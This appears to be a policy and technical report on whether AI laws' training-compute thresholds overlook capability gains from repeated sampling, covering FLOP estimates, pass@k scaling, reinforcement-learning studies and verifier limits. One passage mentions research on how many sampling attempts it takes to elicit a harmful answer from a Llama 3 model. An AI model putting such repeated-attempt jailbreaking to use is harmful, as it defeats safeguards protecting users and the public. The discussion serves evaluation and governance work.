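# Whether training-compute thresholds in AI regulation miss capability gains from repeated sampling

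## What compute thresholds and repeated sampling are

A compute threshold in an AI law is an amount of training computation above which additional duties apply. In repeated sampling, a user, or a program acting for the user, asks a trained model the same question many times and keeps the best answer. This can improve the result considerably without adding to the training computation, so several writers on AI policy have argued that the thresholds miss models that deserve scrutiny. Their argument depends on both engineering and legal claims.

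### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Training runs for language models usually reach 20 to 60% of a chip's maximum speed, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. At 40%, ten thousand A100s would need about three months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

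One can also estimate the figure without knowing anything about the chips. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so the cost is about two operations per parameter. Training needs a further pass that works out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about four more. Hence two rules of thumb:

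training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Inference compute is the computation needed to run the finished model. The training formula gives the same result as an example in the European Commission's guidelines, where training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5×10²² FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the example.

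Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. Training takes about 8×10²⁴ FLOP. Generating each token of an answer then takes 2×10¹¹ FLOP, so a thousand-token answer takes 2×10¹⁴ and a thousand such answers take 2×10¹⁷. Training uses forty million times as much compute as those thousand answers. A single user can therefore generate a thousand answers to a hard question with a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a company that did this for every question from every customer would soon use more compute on answers than it used to train the model.

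Both formulas are approximations, and they need a large correction for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. Erben and colleagues advise counting only those parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for instance, has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, so processing a token takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give a figure more than twenty times higher.

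### Why lawmakers count training

Heim and Koessler give the main reasons for basing a law on training compute. A developer can estimate it while planning a training run, before there is a model to test, and knows it before release. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It rises with cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. Most importantly, it rises with capability. Regular relationships called scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission preferred a single figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities when it set a lower line, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding which models are general-purpose at all. A note by the law firm Slaughter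 and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and defenders such as Heim and Koessler want it used only as a first filter.

The two thresholds that matter most for this report are in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and it places its heaviest duties for models on this class, which this report calls "systemic-risk models". SB 53, which requires transparency from developers of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The most advanced models have since far exceeded both thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, a December 2026 article on a proposal for US federal law, puts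 their training compute at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. A model just under the EU threshold therefore has about a hundredth of the training compute of the leading models.

### Many answers, or one long one

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. Repeated sampling uses this variation by drawing many independent answers to each question. The share of tasks for which at least one answer is correct is called coverage, or pass@k when the number of answers is k.

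When a user wants a single answer, a system that has generated many can use reranking, also known as best-of-n, which scores all the answers and returns the one with the highest score. The scores come from a verifier, which is any procedure that judges whether an answer is correct, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, a suite of tests for computer code, or another model.

Search applies repeated sampling to parts of an answer. The system generates several possible first steps, scores them, drops the poor ones, generates continuations of the rest, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. With a search that called the network thousands of times, the program reached a rating of about 5,185 on the Elo scale used for game players. The same network choosing its moves without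 search was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so all of the difference came from inference compute. Go suits search because every game ends with a definite winner, whereas most questions that people ask a language model have no such clear test of success.

Writers on this subject often discuss repeated sampling alongside another use of inference compute, the reasoning model. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving a single answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this sequential scaling, and repeated sampling parallel scaling, in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. By the formula above, a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens use about as much compute as one chain of 100,000 tokens. However, a model can correct its earlier mistakes within a chain,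 while independent answers cannot build on one another. A chain also ends in one answer, so there is no need to select among several.

For regulation, the most important difference between long reasoning and repeated sampling is that repeated sampling needs no special training, so anyone who can run a model can do it. Developers teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers, and Goemans and colleagues observe that longer inference did little for earlier models. Long reasoning therefore adds something to the training-compute figure, though perhaps only a small amount.

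Much of the evidence concerns long chains of reasoning rather than repeated sampling. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* cites DeepSeek-R1 as a real model that falls below the EU threshold. Its training took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 is a fair example of high capability below the threshold, but it was trained to produce long chains, so its scores don't show what an ordinary model of that size could achieve with a thousand short answers. Some results combine the two methods. Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, in which a model generates several reasoning chains and repeatedly merges them into better ones. This raised a model of only 4 billion parameters to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, which is otherwise much stronger.

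### The argument in five premises

Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), argues that a developer might train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, run it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, and get the performance of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord thought then that this threatened to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. The October version makes the milder claim that the same example "complicates" the use of thresholds, and adds that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) restates the stronger claim, with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP matching one trained on 10²⁶. Both pairs of figures are illustrative and do not come from experiments.

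Taken apart, and limited to repeated sampling, the argument has five premises:

1. Drawing more answers raises coverage.
2. Somebody can turn that gain into usable answers.
3. The gain is large enough to replace a meaningful amount of training.
4. The law does not count the computation spent on sampling.
5. Nothing else in the law catches the model.

Even if repeated sampling raises coverage, compute thresholds may not miss a meaningful capability gain. Higher coverage has no practical use if no verifier can pick out the one correct answer in a thousand. If the gains from sampling soon level off, the model may still be well short of those above the threshold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds such plateaus in benchmark scores from every period studied.

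Ansari found that none of the thresholds in the EU Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and the British code of practice address inference. But Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission has a second route for classifying a model as a systemic risk, even if the model falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord would like regulators to rely more on capability tests, and thinks the EU Act allows this but California's SB 53 does not. The last legal premise may therefore hold in some jurisdictions but not others.

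### Two ways to miss

People who say that thresholds miss the gains from sampling may have either of two failures in mind, and the remedies are different.

One failure, of classification, occurs when the special duties don't apply to a model because it is below the compute threshold, even though with enough samples it performs like models that are subject to them. Caparelli Piochi calls this "threshold decoupling". All five premises are relevant to it.

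The other is a failure of testing. The model is above the line and its developer evaluates it, but with a smaller inference budget (the samples, tokens or money allowed for one task) than its users will later have. Caparelli Piochi calls this "evaluation staleness". It doesn't depend on the size of the training run or the exchange rate between sampling and training. It occurs when more attempts reveal abilities that fewer attempts did not, and someone outside the laboratory will make those attempts. Moving the threshold would not address this, but a better standard of elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out what a model can do, would help. Goemans and colleagues report that developers are starting to set that effort by asking what a person with given resources could get from the model in a given time, rather than by looking for an absolute ceiling.

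### Four cases

Four invented cases keep these questions apart.

In case A, a developer trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and sells it with a mode that draws 1,000 answers to each question and returns the best. The model is a fifth below the EU threshold and far below California's. Sampling would have to improve the model as much as multiplying its training compute by only 1.25 to match a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, but by 125 to match the leading models, which are trained with about 10²⁷. The developer built the mode, knows how customers will use it, and could test the model in the same way.

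In case B, a third party does the same with an open-weight model of that size, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The capability is the same as in case A, but it is unclear who should be responsible for it. The original developer may never learn that the thousand-answer system exists, and Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee all the ways others will use their models. The third party, meanwhile, has not trained a model. A duty to declare the inference budget would also do little here, because Caparelli Piochi, who proposes one, applies it only where the provider controls the machines that run the model, and relies on written disclosure for open-weight models.

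In case C, the developer from case A uses 3×10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers with the model, then filters out the bad ones and trains the model further on the rest. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is enough compute to generate about 15 trillion tokens, more than it was originally trained on. Ord distinguishes this use of inference during development from its use in serving customers, because the benefit ends up in the parameters and every later user gets it without drawing extra samples. If the compute used to generate the answers counts as training compute, the total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP before the further training itself, which puts the model over the EU threshold; otherwise, it may stay under.

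In Case D, a developer tests a model above the compute threshold by giving it one attempt at each task, and customers then give it thousands. The threshold classified the model correctly, but the test didn't measure what the model can do with repeated attempts. The obvious worry is finding flaws in software, because an attacker can make many attempts, needs only one to succeed, and can check each one by seeing whether the break-in works.

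## How the chance of at least one correct answer grows with the number of samples

More answers raise coverage almost by definition, because each additional answer can add to the number of tasks solved but never reduce it. How fast coverage rises, and where it levels off, depends mostly on how many very hard tasks the set contains.

### Pass@k for one task and for many

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

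pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success, and a thousand make it practically certain.

Coverage for a set of tasks is the average of their pass@k values, and it can rise much more slowly than this. Take a set in which the model solves half the tasks with p = 0.1 and the other half with p = 0.001:

| Samples per task | Easier half | Harder half | Coverage |
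|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Almost all of the gain up to 100 samples comes from the easier half of the tasks, and all of the gain after that comes from the harder half. Putting the average success rate, about 5%, into the formula would give 99% coverage at 100 samples instead of 55%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this shortcut always overstates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty. It also shows that if sampling continues indefinitely, coverage approaches 100% minus the share of tasks for which p is exactly zero.

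Nobody can observe p directly. Researchers instead draw n answers to a task, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains no correct answer:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten answers, two of them correct, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 2 in 10 into the first formula would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. The group-counting estimator is unbiased, but it works only when n is at least k, so a claim about 10,000 samples requires drawing 10,000 answers to each task or extrapolating from fewer.

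### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, carried out the founding study of repeated sampling in language models. They used five sets of tasks:

- GSM8K, school arithmetic word problems
- MATH, harder word problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check
- CodeContests, competitive programming problems
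- SWE-bench Lite, real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, which the model must fix by editing the code

For the first four, they drew 10,000 answers to each problem from two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. An attempt at a SWE-bench problem is a long exchange between a model and a set of software tools, so for SWE-bench they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which accepts longer texts, and stopped at 250 attempts per problem.

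Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. GPT-4o beat the three Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each model had a single attempt, but with enough attempts all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. With the same tools, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 using five attempts per problem, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 using one.

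Brown and colleagues then tried weaker models on MATH and CodeContests. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH over the same range. But none of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code. Repeated sampling can raise a small chance of success, but the Pythia models' chance on these problems was too small for 10,000 attempts to produce a correct answer.

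To describe the curves, Brown and colleagues fitted the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are constants for each model and set of tasks. Over several orders of magnitude, many of the curves are close to a straight line when the number of samples is on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. The fit is looser than the scaling laws for training, and it is poor for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F-MATH. Models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Within a family, then, going from one given level of coverage to another takes about the same multiple of samples whichever model one starts with.

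Three of the five sets can be checked automatically, the proofs with Lean and the two programming sets with test suites. On those sets, higher coverage means more solved problems, apart from errors in the tests. GSM8K and MATH have no checker that works without the answer key, so Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. On MATH, coverage for the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the best improvement from any of these selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

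### Why the average follows a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that, oddly, coverage in these results improves much more slowly than the formula for a single task predicts. In Brown's formula, the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks as a power of k. When coverage is high, that quantity is almost the same as the share of tasks still unsolved, so multiplying the number of samples by ten cuts the unsolved share by about the same factor each time. For a single task, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. At p = 0.1, every 22 additional attempts cut it by a factor of about ten.

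The unsolved share can follow a power law because tasks differ in p, the chance that the model solves them in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. After 100 attempts, for example, these are the tasks that the model solves less than once in a hundred tries. If the share of tasks with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, then the unsolved share after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. The chance that any one task remains unsolved falls exponentially with k, but the average falls more slowly because it depends on harder tasks as k grows.

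Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in both directions. If the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like C·p^(b−1), the negative logarithm of coverage approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in coverage implies a density of that form. They found such a heavy tail of very hard tasks in the Pythia results on MATH. They also explain an exception from another team's tests of how many attempts it takes to get a harmful answer, where attempts on one Llama 3 model succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt had worked within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average improvement. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the result as two regimes, a power law where the tail is heavy and a faster decline where nearly impossible tasks are rare enough.

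Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived a power law from variation in difficulty across tasks. The model represents the chance of failure on each task with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The power law's exponent is about 0.35 when fitted to Brown's data, so ten times as many samples would cut the unsolved share to about 45% of its previous value. Levi's formula also includes a maximum coverage, which may be below 100%.

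But Levi could fit the same curves by assuming instead that attempts at a task are correlated, so each new one adds less than the last. The average curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Variation in difficulty between problems is the better explanation, because the sampling program draws each answer separately from the same probabilities, and Bay and Yearick estimate that the remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem is near zero.

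### How far a curve can be extended

The heavy tail makes extrapolation risky because coverage at large k depends on tasks the model never solves in a small test. A curve of Brown's form through the two SWE-bench figures, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, would reach about 70% at 2,500 attempts. But if the model could never solve 40% of the problems, coverage could not exceed 60%, and 250 attempts might not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

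Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasting methods on tasks with 10,000 recorded attempts each. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts with the full record. The usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. It did badly partly because the estimates for different k reuse the same answers, so the points on the curve are not independent. The earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated coverage at large k. The most accurate method was to fit a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, while spending most of the sampling budget on the hardest tasks. Kazdan and colleagues could not check forecasts for anything rarer than one success in 10,000, and they note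 that AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude higher.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares a task with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to one with a rate of 1 in 100,000. In 256 attempts, each will most likely produce no correct answers, so the two look identical. In 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second. Yang also fitted models of task difficulty to the results of 256 attempts per task and used them to predict small differences between trained models at 4,096 attempts. The margins of error were about ten times the size of the differences. A developer who tests a model with a hundred samples per task therefore learns a good deal about what users can get from a hundred samples, but little about what an attacker could get from a million.

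### Lucky guesses

High coverage may mean little if a task has few possible answers. Random guessing on a question with four choices gives 94% coverage after ten attempts. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per question would "solve" 64% of the questions. A language model's guesses are better than random, since it can usually rule out most of the range.

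Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning in 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems, and found it valid in more than 90%. Luck should matter most on problems that the model answered correctly at most a tenth of the time. Of the 15 chains they read for those problems, 11 were valid and one was not. The other three were for a problem with a mistake in its answer key. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and the problems are easy.

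The objection is much weaker for proofs and programs. Guessing a complete proof that Lean accepts is practically impossible, and a random edit is very unlikely to fix a software bug and pass the project's tests. The rise from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite is therefore stronger evidence of ability than near-perfect coverage on word problems. For some risks, such as computer break-ins, a successful attack does the same harm whether it came from ability or a lucky guess.

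### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or moves it to the first sample

Most of the models Brown tested predate the reasoning models that developers now train with reinforcement learning. Thresholds count the compute used for this training but not the compute used for repeated sampling. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give occasionally, a model without that training could produce correct answers to the same tasks by drawing more samples.

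In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not had reinforcement learning, caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 samples. During one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell.

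Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave a high probability to the trained models' answers, which suggests that the base models could already produce those solutions. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from worked answers written by a stronger one, raised coverage at every number of samples.

One reply is that the base models were guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each answer. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, at every number of samples up to 1,024.

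Guessing can explain only part of the disagreement, however. Lucky guesses should matter a great deal on the AIME, where each problem has 1,000 possible answers and the models got 1,024 attempts. But Wen and colleagues found little difference on two easier sets of problems and no improvement on Minerva, and they tested only one pair of models in detail. Yue and colleagues also saw the base model overtake the trained one in programming, where guessing rarely works. They also read the reasoning for the GSM8K problems that each model found hardest but still solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

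Other replies give examples of tasks that seem beyond the base model's reach. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that reads images on finding routes through mazes. The base model failed all 512 attempts on the longer mazes. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, on which it had consistently failed before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, so the change in the total understated how many had been gained. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised coverage at 256 samples above the base model's.

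Two experiments support a middle position. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from examples one or two strategies for a type of artificial problem. Reinforcement learning then taught them to choose the better strategy and apply it to longer problems, but added no new strategy. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

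Yang's September 2026 study is the most careful test so far, and it weakens the evidence that base models overtake their trained versions. Yang reanalysed nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Many of the curves crossed, but only one crossing was statistically significant, and only narrowly, without a correction for the number of models tested. The length limit on answers could also create or hide a crossing. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its trained version, and unfinished answers counted as wrong.

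Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the study's other problem sets. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters led their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points with one sample, but trailed it by about two points with 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

A small number of problems accounted for the whole loss. For each of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the trained model never solved 33 problems that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts. On these problems, the trained models gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Training could also have opposite effects on equally difficult problems. The base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, and after training it solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

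In a further experiment, Yang trained four versions of one small model with reinforcement learning and measured coverage up to 4,096 samples on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples. At 4,096 samples they were 10 to 17 problems behind, which is within the margin of error. Another version, trained on worked solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

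These studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model solve on its first sample problems it could already solve with many samples, and adds some new ability on tasks the base model almost always fails. The gains from training and from sampling therefore overlap, so one cannot add Brown's improvements to the scores of a model that has already had this training. It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading models, because Yue, Wen and Yang all tested models with at most 32 billion parameters.

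### Coverage on current models

Coverage still rises with repeated attempts on recent models, but no single curve fits them all. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 in October 2025 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the last, and coverage seemed to be approaching a limit below 50%. Coverage rose more slowly than in Brown's study, where it followed nearly straight lines. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 57% of the problems at least once.

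Newer models soon solved problems that earlier models had not solved in repeated runs. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, all models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier in earlier runs. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of that tier's problems at least once in ten runs, and that all models together had by then solved 42%. In one of those ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem that no model had solved before. The stronger GPT-5.4 Pro also did so, apparently with a shortcut from a 2011 preprint. A plateau limits what more samples from the same model can add, but a newer model may still solve more problems.

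Results on programs that come with a proof of correctness look more like Brown's. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on writing such programs and found no plateau over several orders of magnitude of inference compute. Much of that compute went into letting the models revise their work after feedback, so the result does not isolate the effect of independent sampling. When a single GPT-5 agent worked step by step, starting a second independent attempt became better than continuing the first after 22 calls to the model. When a GPT-5 system split the problem among several agents, continuing the first attempt was better for up to about 1,200 calls.

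## How a system picks the right answer from many samples

Coverage counts a task as solved if any sampled answer is correct, but a user needs to know which answer is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, therefore writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct answer is among the samples times the chance that the system selects it. More samples always help with the first, but their effect on the second depends on the selection method, and some methods select worse with more samples.

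### Majority voting

The simplest method needs no verifier. The system counts how often each final answer occurs and returns the most common one. This works well when the model's mistakes are scattered and badly when they agree. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and the rest of its answers are all different and all wrong:

| Samples | Coverage | Majority vote correct |
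|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 42% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.5% |

Ten samples are better than one because the scattered answers rarely get more than one vote each, so they rarely win. With more samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, which is wrong in this example. Over a set of tasks, the accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is correct. On Brown's MATH answers, where coverage was nearly complete, Iyengar found that voting with the smaller Llama model levelled off near 43%.

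Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers. Two correct programs or essays will almost never be identical. Voting also can't select a correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts, unless every wrong answer is rarer still. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) makes the same point in favour of verifiers, which can pick out a correct answer however rare it is.

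### Proof checkers and unit tests

The most reliable verifiers are proof checkers. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a system can keep sampling until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call this an oracle verifier. Lean may fail to confirm a valid proof, for example by running out of time, but the system then usually needs only a few more samples. It can therefore solve practically every problem for which its samples include a correct proof. The remaining risk is that whoever translates the question into Lean makes a mistake, so that the proof is valid but answers a different question.

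Unit tests, the usual check for code, run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass all of them and still fail on an input the tests leave out. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One sampled program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

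A system also needs to have tests before it can use them to pick an answer. Brown's SWE-bench experiment judged success with tests that came with the benchmark, but a programmer fixing a new bug usually has nothing equivalent. Stroebl and colleagues note that human-written tests are rare in real use, so a system would have to generate its own, and those may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

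### The limit set by a faulty verifier

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Among N answers, about Np are correct, and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts about N(1 − p)f wrong answers. If the system returns one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is correct is

Np / (Np + N(1 − p)f) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

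N cancels, so drawing more samples does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. With p = 0.01, an accepted answer is correct about 50% of the time if f = 0.01 and about 91% of the time if f = 0.001.

Sampling still helps until the verifier has accepted something. Iyengar derives the exact chance of success for any N, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing:

success = p / s × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + (1 − p)f

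Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given answer. For p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Samples | No wrong answers accepted | 0.1% accepted | 1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

The three verifiers are almost equally good at ten samples, so a small trial would hardly tell them apart, but at a thousand the worst one loses half of the coverage. Extrapolating from small trials is therefore even riskier for selected answers than for coverage. In Iyengar's tests with a simulated faulty verifier, a power law fitted to 32 samples per task kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. Its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for the formula.

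Real verifiers also reject some correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that verifiers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses. If the verifier accepts a share t of the correct answers, tp replaces p in the numerator and in s, which also lowers the ceiling unless f is zero.

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest tasks. With f = 0.01, an accepted answer is correct 92% of the time when p is 0.1, but only 9% of the time when p is 0.001. As the previous section explained, the gains in coverage at large numbers of samples come from tasks with very small p, so a faulty verifier loses most of those gains. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed this pattern on mathematical problems. The study grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted an answer. Human experts rechecked a sample of the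 accepted answers and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same recheck underestimated this share.

### Experiments with imperfect tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both have extended versions with many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check which accepted programs were really correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and all wrote 50 per MBPP task.

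Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For several of those models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. With these tests as the verifier, such a model cannot match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many samples it draws.

In a further experiment, each correct program earned one point and each wrong program that passed the tests lost between zero and eight. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Part of the explanation is that, at that penalty, an accepted program is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later come mostly from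 hard tasks, where a smaller share of accepted programs are correct. The best number varied between models, however. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when the penalty was small, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

The experiments show the effect of poor tests, and Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with particularly poor tests caused most of it. Sampling did better in Iyengar's later analysis of CodeContests, where the public tests rarely accept wrong programs. Iyengar tested 10,000 recorded programs per problem from each of three models. Raising the budget for each problem from the compute an 8-billion-parameter model uses for four answers to the compute it uses for 256 raised the share of problems solved from 2.9% to 15.3%. A problem counted as solved only if the submitted program passed the public tests and was correct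 on the full set, so the gain remains after selection. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same results with 5 to 25% less compute.

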